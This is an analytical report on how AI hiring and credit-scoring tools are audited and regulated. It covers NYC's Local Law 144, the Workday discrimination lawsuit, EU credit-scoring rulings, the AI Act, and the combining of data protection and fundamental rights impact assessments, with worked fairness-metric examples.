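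New York City lets an employer rely on pooled data if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor historical data from its own use. The pooled data can come from employers that hired for different kinds of jobs. Employer A could therefore publish the ratio of 0.96 after handing over its 1,000 records. It could also choose an audit of its own records alone, but it has a clear incentive to use the pooled data instead.

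Some pooling is reasonable because a small employer can't calculate meaningful ratios from a few dozen applicants, but that doesn't justify hiding the results of an employer with 1,000. The city could require large contributors to publish their own ratios beside the pooled ones, which would take little extra work because the auditor already has the data.

A woman rejected by Employer A could calculate the 0.60 ratio and use it in a lawsuit. That ratio and the published 0.96 only appear to contradict each other, because they describe different populations. The 0.60 ratio is more relevant to whether Employer A discriminated.

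### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

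This is close to a direct contradiction, because both teams checked whether the same companies had complied with the same law. The state's count is more credible because city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But the 17 violations are only potential ones, and the department declined to investigate them all fully, so nobody has established the correct number.

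Both counts also leave out employers that used a tool and published nothing, which may be the most common violation. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so these employers would not be on them. The city would probably learn about them only from a complaint. When the state auditors tested the city's telephone line with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

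The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most of the test calls were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer review of bias audits. Timko and Schmidt add that it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

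### The case against Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, many of them to manage hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and, by his account, got none of them. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, and other applicants have joined him. They allege that its screening tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Most of the dispute concerns disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another, and the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

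| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Would a Local Law 144 audit measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, 40 and over | More than 15,000 people have joined; Workday wants to split up the group | No |
| Disability | Proceeding, including claims about indirect signs of illness | No |
| Race, Black applicants | Proceeding; the plaintiffs want a class action | Yes |
| Sex | Proceeding; the plaintiffs want a class action | Yes |
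| Race, Asian American applicants | The judge dismissed it on procedural grounds | Yes |

The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed it to proceed as a collective action, which lets people with similar claims opt in to one case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a low bar. Workday argues that federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin ruled that it does, and in July 2026 refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

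The disability claim concerns information that an employer might not recognise as medical. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment or past medical leave. Lin let that claim go ahead in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

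Local Law 144 requires the employer, not the vendor, to make sure an audit exists, but the vendor is the defendant in this case. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that under California law, a company that carries out hiring functions as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. Employers can't necessarily pass the blame to the vendor either. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

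### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race, age or disability. It also said that testing under its "Responsible AI program" confirms that the tools do not harm protected groups.

The point about qualifications does little to answer a claim of disparate impact. Software that never sees a medical record can still give someone a lower score for a two-year gap in employment, which is more common among people who have had cancer treatment. The point about hiring decisions is stronger, but if employers treat the scores as no more important than other evidence, the tools fall outside Local Law 144 and nobody has to audit them.

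On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and split up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. According to Mills, the hearing on whether to split up the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

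Lin considered differences between employers at the preliminary stage. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she accepted that the system might affect some groups of applicants less than others, or not at all. That would not defeat the claim if a unified policy existed and statistics could prove its net effect. The plaintiffs now need evidence that hundreds of employers' use of three configurable features amounts to a unified policy.

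The pooling problem therefore affects both sides. If customers' settings vary too much for one trial, they also vary too much for the results of one pooled bias audit to apply to every customer. But if the plaintiffs add up applicants from hundreds of employers, they could find a disparity that no single employer has, as in the example of Employers C and D. Their experts would need to compare applicants for similar jobs at the same employer before combining the results.

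The city's guidance exempts tools that scan a résumé bank or reach out to people who haven't applied for the job. Fetch would probably need no audit when it does this, even if it consistently overlooked Black workers, who might then never know that the job existed.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't check most of the testing that Workday cites. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protects the company's bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning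 the tests outside court did not waive the privilege. Lin upheld her ruling in June.

Favro's *AI Governance* notes that the court found the tests had "probative value" for the disparate impact claims, although they were not the best evidence. Better evidence would come from employers' records of who applied and who advanced. But Workday's customers own those records under their contracts, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains, and the court would not order Workday to produce them. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed other organisations for the same information, some told them to ask Workday.

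At least one outside audit exists. *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (Gafni, 2026) reports that Workday did not claim privilege over a consultant's 2023 audit of Spotlight under Local Law 144. The audit covers one of the three features in the case and was done before Workday acquired Spotlight in 2024 by buying HiredScore. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Corsight cited in Essex, would not replace such an audit because it does not report selection rates.

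*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators, since mixing the two could forfeit legal privilege. This is sensible for a defendant, but it would let a company publish a favourable audit while its lawyers held an unfavourable test of the same tool, and outsiders comparing assessments could not discover the contradiction. Nothing public shows that Workday has done this. The firm also warns that relying on favourable test results in court puts the privilege at risk. Workday would therefore have difficulty using its tests to prove its public statement that the tools do no harm unless it disclosed the data.

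### Which disagreements are direct

A Local Law 144 audit can't contradict the age and disability claims, because it doesn't compare outcomes by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, avoids the term "bias audit" partly because the audits cover only race and gender. A tool could do perfectly on an audit's comparison of men and women and still reject older people far more often. Suppose it selects 50% of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 20% of 1,000 older applicants, with no difference between men and women in the same age group. If half of each age group are women, the selection rate is 35% for both sexes and the impact ratio is 1.

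On the race and sex claims, an auditor and a court expert could directly contradict each other only if they examined the same version of a tool at the same employers over the same period, and compared selection rates in the same way. The 2023 Spotlight audit is unlikely to meet those conditions, because the proposed classes cover three features, hundreds of employers and six years. A good ratio in that audit would be some evidence in Workday's favor on race and sex, though it could hide an employer like Employer A.

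Workday says its tools do not harm protected groups, which directly contradicts the allegations of the job applicants suing it. The company's tests are confidential, and the applicants have not yet proved their case. Employers hold the records that could do the most to settle the dispute.

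## Credit scoring under banking, data protection and AI law

Lenders have better evidence about their decisions than employers, who seldom learn whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Every loan a lender makes ends in repayment or default, and lenders have built statistical scores from those records for decades. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a note from the European Banking Authority (EBA), reports that 92% of EU banks use AI, though not necessarily to decide on loans.

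A model that scores borrowers falls under several sets of EU rules. Bank supervisors check whether it predicts losses, and data protection authorities check how the lender uses it on individuals. From December 2027 the AI Act will also treat it as high-risk. These authorities could reach different conclusions from the same accurate records.

### What a bank supervisor tests

Suppose a bank builds a model for consumer loans. The model sorts people into three grades, each with a predicted default rate, and the bank plans to refuse everyone in grade 3. To test the model, the bank runs it on 20,000 old loans, half of them to people from ethnic group A and half to people from group B, and checks who defaulted.

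| Grade | Predicted default rate | Group A borrowers | Group A defaults | Group B borrowers | Group B defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7,400 | 148 | 3,550 | 71 |
| 2 | 18% | 1,400 | 252 | 4,050 | 729 |
| 3 | 50% | 1,200 | 600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| All | | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Under the internal ratings-based approach, an EU bank may use its own models, with its supervisor's permission, to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. The supervisor wants to know whether the model ranks borrowers correctly, so that worse grades default more often, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that predicted default rates match the actual ones. For example, if a model predicts default rates of 1%, 9% and 25% for three grades and the actual rates are twice as high, the ranking is correct, but the bank would expect 1,500 defaults instead of 3,000 and could hold too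 little capital.

The invented model passes both tests. It is even calibrated within each group, since half of the grade 3 borrowers in A defaulted, as did half of those in B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this property as what a decision-maker needs to set one threshold for everyone, but notes that other definitions of fairness compete with it. A supervisor concerned with the bank's total losses has no reason to object to the model.

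### Why the same model fails another test

Among borrowers who repaid, however, the model would have refused group B at more than twice the rate of group A. It would have refused 600 of the 9,000 in group A (6.7%) and 1,200 of the 8,000 in group B (15%).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that such gaps are unavoidable under common conditions. The paper examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, and an equation explains why:

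FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For a lender, the symbols mean the following.

- p is the share of a group that defaults.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused people who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model refuses.

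The equation can be derived by counting people. In a group of N people, pN default, and the model catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each defaulter it catches, it also refuses (1 − PPV) / PPV people who would have repaid. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of reliable borrowers it refuses. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who repay cancels N and gives the FPR.

In the invented example, PPV is 0.5 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, so the middle term is 1 and the last is 0.6. Group A has a default rate of 10%, which gives an FPR of 0.1/0.9 × 0.6, or 6.7%. Group B has a default rate of 20%, which gives an FPR of 0.2/0.8 × 0.6, or 15%. The whole gap comes from the difference in default rates.

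A bank could instead aim for the same error rates in both groups, with an FPR of 6.7% and an FNR of 40%. But then 69% of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted, compared with 50% in group A, so a refusal would no longer indicate the same default risk in both groups. When default rates differ, an imperfect model that catches any defaulters cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups.

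Chouldechova also warns against confusing calibration with equal PPV. If the bank refused grade 2 as well, the score would still be calibrated, but about 33% of the people refused in group A would have defaulted, compared with 30% in group B. The FPR would rise to 19% in group A and 57% in group B. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when default rates differ, a calibrated score cannot have the same average for reliable borrowers in both groups and also the same average for defaulters in both groups.

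*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a study of scoring people with short credit histories, counts this result among the foundations of fair lending research. A selection-rate audit of the kind New York requires for hiring would miss the gap, since the bank approves 88% of group A and 76% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.86.

### When a score is a decision

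Data protection authorities first consider the person whom the bank refuses. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This plainly covers software that rejects an online loan application by itself, but it is less obvious whether the article applies when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan.

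SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to show her the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and she went to court.

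The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. They also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave borrowers unprotected. The credit agency, SCHUFA, knew how it had produced the score but said it took no decision. The banks decided whether to lend but generally could not explain the score. Each company could have sent the borrower to the other, leaving the risk uncovered.

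Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When scoring relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises scoring must also require sound statistical methods and measures to prevent errors and discriminatory effects. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the judges left the German court to decide whether the score had been decisive, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the requirements.

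The result for the invented bank depends on what its staff do. Suppose loan officers review every application in grade 3. If they approve one in 200, the score effectively determines the outcome. If they approve 80 in 200 after looking at payslips and savings, it probably doesn't. The model and its error rates before review are the same in both cases, so testing the model alone could not show which case applies.

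### What the lender must explain

The CJEU addressed explanations in a second case, C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more about the assessment.

The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The invented bank could tell an applicant, for example, that she would have been in grade 2 with two fewer missed payments. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must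 give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then balances the interests. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The Austrian case also involved an almost direct contradiction. According to the Austrian court, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy. Someone who received only the refusal would not have known about this difference. The CJEU held that the company must explain any such difference.

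However, the bank could give every refused applicant an accurate and helpful explanation without any of them learning that reliable borrowers in group B were more than twice as likely to be refused. Conversely, a system could pass a fairness test based on error rates while giving a protected group less chance to challenge a refusal. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes scoring systems that combine a transparent scorecard with an opaque machine-learning component. Such a system could have equal error rates overall but send more people from the protected group to the opaque component, where the explanations are weaker.

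### How the AI Act treats the model

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out which credit models will be high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

Loan officers' judgment could take the bank outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but human review does not change the model's high-risk classification. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not cover systems that profile people, and the CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling.

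The classification depends much more on the bank's purpose. Under the draft, a system that scores people for mortgages or ordinary consumer credit is high-risk, but one used solely for holiday loans or premium credit cards is not, because the Commission does not consider these essential services. A system that only sets the interest rate is also not high-risk, even if it uses someone's credit score. A system that both scores the borrower and sets the rate is high-risk. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people the same rights whether a bank refuses them a holiday loan or a mortgage.

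There is also some doubt about which models count as AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that this is unsettled where a bank combines statistical techniques with automated inference, and that banks are making conservative assumptions as a result. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same applicant for the same reason, with only one of them subject to the AI Act.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, from 2 December 2027, even private lenders must carry out a FRIA if they score individuals. The invented bank's FRIA should record the gap between 6.7% and 15%. A DPIA could record it too, but a research ethics note that Rijo summarises found that DPIAs in practice pay limited attention to rights other than data protection.

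The AI Act does not state how large a gap is acceptable or which error rate to compare. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for requiring companies to avoid discriminatory effects without giving them a metric or method. One bank could measure calibration and accurately report no bias, while another with an identical model could measure false positives and accurately report a serious problem.

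To measure either quantity by ethnic group, a bank needs to know its borrowers' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that since July 2026, Article 4a has let providers and deployers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access, delete it after the check and document their reasons. This removes a legal obstacle, but many banks have never collected the data and will have to ask borrowers for it or estimate it. Age and sex are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so banks can test for differences by age or sex more easily.

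ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, urges banks to start testing now. It told IT Finanzmagazin that correcting a bias takes months, because the bank has to rework the data, retrain the model and adjust its procedures.

The draft guidelines give banks a reason to delay changing older models. Systems already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt unless the bank later makes a significant change to their design. A bank that finds a bias in an older model in 2028 might therefore bring that model under the high-risk rules by fixing it. Few banks could put off changes for long, however, because a model's predictions become less accurate as the economy changes.

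### Why better evidence does not settle it

The invented model would get three different verdicts.

| Rules | What the authority asks | Verdict on the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Banking law | Does it rank borrowers and predict default rates correctly? | Pass |
| GDPR | Does the score decide, and can a refused person understand and contest it? | Depends on the loan officers, the legal exception and the explanation |
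| AI Act | Is the use high-risk, and which groups could it harm? | High-risk; the FRIA should record the gap, but no automatic ban follows |

These verdicts only appear to contradict each other. In the Essex facial recognition case, a larger test could have shown whether the software really detected one group more reliably. Here the bank already knows all 20,000 outcomes, and testing 20 million loans with the same default rates would give the same result, because the equation holds for any number of people.

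A more accurate model would help borrowers without removing the disparity. If PPV rose to 0.8 and FNR fell to 0.2 in both groups, the FPR would fall to 2.2% in group A and 5% in group B. The gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.8, a large improvement for reliable borrowers in group B. But they would still be 2.25 times as likely to be refused as reliable borrowers in group A, because that ratio depends only on the two default rates.

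The bank could close the gap by approving more people from group B. To bring that group's FPR down to 6.7%, it would have to approve about 1,333 of the 2,400 people in grade 3. Half of them would default, adding about 667 bad loans. The bank would also be treating applicants with the same score differently because of their ethnicity, which discrimination law generally prohibits. It could instead apply a more lenient cutoff to everyone, but this would mean more defaults in both groups.

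Better evidence could still matter if it showed the default rates were misleading. Group B might default more often partly because lenders charge it higher interest. Lenders also rarely find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so a model trained only on approved loans can repeat old mistakes. Correcting these problems might bring the measured default rates closer together, and if they became equal, the mathematical conflict would disappear. If a difference remained, somebody would have to decide which errors matter most. Chouldechova similarly describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

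### The banking authority's mapping

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with the duties that banks and payment firms already had under EU banking and payments law. The comparison focused on credit scoring, and the EBA found no significant contradictions. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* notes that the EBA also wrote to the European Commission about it.

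This is plausible as a finding about legal texts. Both sets of rules call for good data, documentation, risk management and human responsibility, and a bank can meet all these demands at once. The AI Act also lets banks meet some of its quality management duties through the internal governance rules they already follow.

But comparing the legal texts cannot show whether one model can pass every test that supervisors derive from them. The requirements to predict defaults accurately and avoid discrimination are compatible, but a model cannot have both equal positive predictive value and equal error rates across groups whose default rates differ, and neither law specifies which the bank should choose. Hogan Lovells cautions that the EBA's finding does not mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly, or that satisfying a prudential supervisor automatically means complying with the AI Act.

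The mapping also doesn't show what banks do in practice. According to Linklaters, the European Central Bank (ECB) found only a few examples of banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. A bank with poor records could fail to comply with both laws even if the laws agreed.

Capital models show how hard it can be to apply two compatible sets of rules to one system. Under the Commission's draft, a model that only calculates capital requirements is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to score applicants. Yet banking law allows a bank to use its internal ratings for capital only if they play an essential role in its credit approvals, a condition known as the use test. The draft states that the use test does not by itself make a capital model high-risk, and that a bank may run a separate scoring system that takes the capital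 model's output as an input. Only the scoring system would then be high-risk. Authorities would have to decide case by case whether a bank really had two systems or had merely described one system as two. DLA Piper (2026) welcomes the clarification but doubts that it will resolve many of the sector's difficulties.

### The warning of "chaos" and who supervises what

Four months before the EU adopted the AI Act, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the European Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk. The EBA's finding does not refute this, because the EBA compared the rules and the policy-maker was worried about the authorities that apply them.

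Nobody has been able to test the warning, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement of these duties.

For now, the ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, and national authorities supervise the others. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR against both banks and credit agencies. Under the AI Act, the national financial supervisor is by default the market surveillance authority for AI that regulated lenders use in their financial services, but a country may choose another body. The Commission writes the classification guidelines but does not normally inspect a bank's credit model. Giving the surveillance role to financial supervisors makes the predicted conflict less likely, because many banks will deal with a supervisor they already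 know.

Several authorities will still be involved. *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a Swedish government inquiry proposed putting the telecoms regulator in overall charge of market surveillance, with the financial supervisor and the data protection authority sharing responsibility for high-risk AI. The financial supervisor supports its part of the plan. A credit agency such as SCHUFA is not a bank, so one authority might check its model while another checks the banks that buy its scores.

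A real conflict could arise when a bank has to change a model. Suppose that in 2028 a national market surveillance authority tells a large eurozone bank to reduce the gap in false positives between groups A and B. If the bank also uses the model for capital, it needs the ECB's approval before using a materially changed version. Under the draft guidelines, a changed version that the bank is only testing does not count as in service until the approval arrives. This solves part of the problem, but the guidelines do not specify what the bank should do if the ECB rejects the change because the new version predicts defaults less accurately.

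## Combining data protection and fundamental rights assessments in the EU

A bank that must complete both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for its credit model will describe the same borrowers, data and loan officers in each. The AI Act lets the bank build the FRIA on the DPIA, and a Catalan template puts both in one document. Combining them should save some writing, but it is less clear that it helps find more risks.

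### What Article 27(4) leaves open

Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, if a deployer's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already meets some of the obligations for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The deployer can therefore reuse earlier work but must still carry out a FRIA for whatever the DPIA does not cover.

Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, point out that no other article or recital explains how to combine the two assessments. They consider two readings. A deployer could start from a finished data protection impact assessment and add what is missing, or it could carry out both assessments together. The first suits an agency that adds AI to a service it assessed years ago, though it would have to check that the old description is still accurate.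 The second suits a new system, because the team can collect the facts once for both.

Article 27(4) of the AI Act doesn't specify whether one document can satisfy both the Act and the GDPR, or who decides whether a data protection impact assessment meets a fundamental rights impact assessment obligation. The data protection authority might accept a list of affected people that the market surveillance authority considers incomplete.

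The data protection and fundamental rights assessments go to different authorities, so a deployer that merges them also has to decide whether to send the market surveillance authority the whole document, including security weaknesses it would not normally disclose.

Article 27(5) requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for deployers, "including through an automated tool". Pandit and Rintamäki note that this could mean a checklist for deciding whether a FRIA is necessary, software for carrying one out, or just a way to send the results to the authority.

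### What a deployer can reuse

To see how far the two assessments overlap, Pandit and Rintamäki listed the information each one needs. They found 18 items for a DPIA, from the purposes of the processing to where it happens. For a FRIA they found six groups, covering the system's intended purpose, the people and organisations involved, the data, the deployment, the system's origins and its operation. The table summarises their comparison and shows what happens at the end of each assessment.

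| Part of the assessment | What the DPIA can supply | What the FRIA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, personal data, people, scale, profiling, automated decisions | The provider's intended purpose, non-personal data, period and frequency of use, user interface, how the provider built the system, planned changes |
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the processing is justified | Whether using AI for this purpose is justified |
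| Risks | Sources, threats, likelihood and severity for people whose data it is | Harm to anyone the system affects, including people it wrongly excludes; foreseeable misuse |
| Safeguards | Encryption, pseudonymisation, backups, staff policies | Human oversight, internal governance, a way to complain |
| Last step | Consulting the data protection authority if high risk remains | Notifying the market surveillance authority |

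The description is the easiest part to reuse. The legal basis for processing personal data belongs only in the DPIA. The risk sections are harder to merge because a DPIA covers more kinds of rights and a FRIA covers more people.

Pandit and Rintamäki's list for the FRIA is longer than Article 27 requires. They filled the article's gaps with duties from elsewhere in the Act, including the technical documentation that providers must keep. A deployer has no general right to see that documentation, so it may be unable to describe, for example, how the provider labelled the training data. Pandit and Rintamäki also read a test of necessity and proportionality into the FRIA, although they acknowledge that the Act does not directly use these terms. The test is worth including because it requires the deployer to consider whether it needs the system at all, but a deployer that left it out would have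 a reasonable defence.

They put the work in five stages:

1. Decide whether the law requires a FRIA.
2. Bring in the existing DPIA, if there is one.
3. Collect the missing information and identify what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences.
4. Work out what those consequences mean for particular rights.
5. Notify the authority.

The example for the third and fourth stages is an automated passport gate that is less accurate for travellers with certain racial characteristics. The assessor starts with the consequences, such as exclusion from the gate, delay and distress, and then considers which rights these affect. If the border authority offers no working alternative, it limits the traveller's right to non-discrimination, and leaving the problem unresolved may violate that right. The remedy is to find out when the gate fails, reduce the bias and have an officer ready to check passports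 by hand. A team that started from a list of data protection principles might have recorded the same fault only as inaccurate data.

Pandit and Rintamäki propose the five stages and describe the work as preliminary. They go too far in suggesting that a FRIA can serve to obtain authorisation, because Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval.

### Which high-risk uses need both

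Annex III of the AI Act lists 25 high-risk uses, such as scoring borrowers and filtering job applications. According to Pandit and Rintamäki, 22 of them require a data protection impact assessment and the other three may require one.

*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, by Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues, compares Annex III with all the conditions that require a DPIA under the GDPR, the EDPB's guidelines and the lists published by data protection authorities in 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Its *Annex III index* adds 36 narrower cases to Annex III's 25 uses, for a total of 61. A DPIA is always necessary in 21 of these, depends on further facts in 38 and is unnecessary in two. The proportion that always needs a DPIA is much lower than 22 out of 25 because the added cases depend on details such as whether a school system processes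 children's data.

The national lists vary widely. Poland has 31 triggers, France and Greece have 30 each, and Malta and Sweden have 15. Each list includes ten triggers that come from the GDPR and apply everywhere, so Poland has 21 others and Sweden has five. Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece list the use of AI as a trigger. These counts are provisional because the study reports 94 distinct triggers in one place and 100 in another, while its table has 106 rows.

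This variation matters less than it seems for most high-risk uses. Only six countries specifically list creditworthiness checks, but a bank in any of the 30 needs a DPIA to score borrowers because the GDPR itself requires one. The national lists matter more for uses such as AI that controls a water network. Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's guidelines automatically require a DPIA for that, so if the system processed some personal data, a utility might need one in Germany but not in Sweden. The utility would have no FRIA to combine with a DPIA in either country, because critical infrastructure is exempt from the FRIA requirement.

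### The Catalan template

Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, presented a model for carrying out a FRIA in January 2025. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group that wrote it. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* joins this kind of assessment to a DPIA, and an organisation completes it in this order:

1. It answers some yes-or-no questions about the project, including whether it uses personal data or prohibited AI practices, whether the AI could affect the rights of the people concerned or of third parties, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same results.
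2. It describes the personal data, the processing, the AI system and everyone involved.
3. It decides separately whether it needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.
4. In the DPIA, it examines the legal basis, necessity and proportionality, asks for the views of the people whose data it uses, and checks that they can exercise rights such as access and objection. It then estimates the security risks before and after its safeguards.
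5. In the FRIA, it answers a scoping questionnaire, rates the risks to rights and records how it will manage them.

The template saves work in steps 1 and 2, which serve both assessments. The question about third parties at the start also prompts the team to think about people who are not in the database.

The form's design still favours data protection. The DPIA takes up about 40 of the 64 pages and the FRIA takes up five. Page counts are a crude measure, but the order of the sections also favours data protection. A team that works through them in order will have described its project "in relation to data processing" and spent most of its time on the GDPR before it considers other rights, such as the right to housing assistance.

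APDCAT also released free software for the FRIA alone in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that users describe the system, select the rights it could affect, and give four ratings for each right. They then enter safeguards, and the program recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. The data stays on the user's computer. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, so a user who doesn't select the right to non-discrimination will get a report that omits it.

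According to Rijo, the Catalan model's developers applied it to four real cases before presenting it. The Politecnico di Torino said these cases showed that organisations could streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. An APDCAT official later said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference. This is encouraging evidence that people can use the model, but it concerns the FRIA alone and does not establish that the model finds risks a good DPIA would miss.

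### Why each right needs its own rating

Under the template, the assessor rates the risk to each right using four judgments. The assessor estimates the likelihood of a harm from its probability and exposure, meaning how many people could suffer it. Severity is based on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it and reverse its effects. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity to get the overall risk to that right.

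Mantelero has since prepared a methodology for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) separates planning and risk identification from risk analysis and management, and includes a worked case study. The European Commission's research department published the note in May, but according to its legal notice, the note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations. The note describes its method as aligned with the AI Act. A bank or a city could therefore choose to follow it, but an authority would not have to accept the result.

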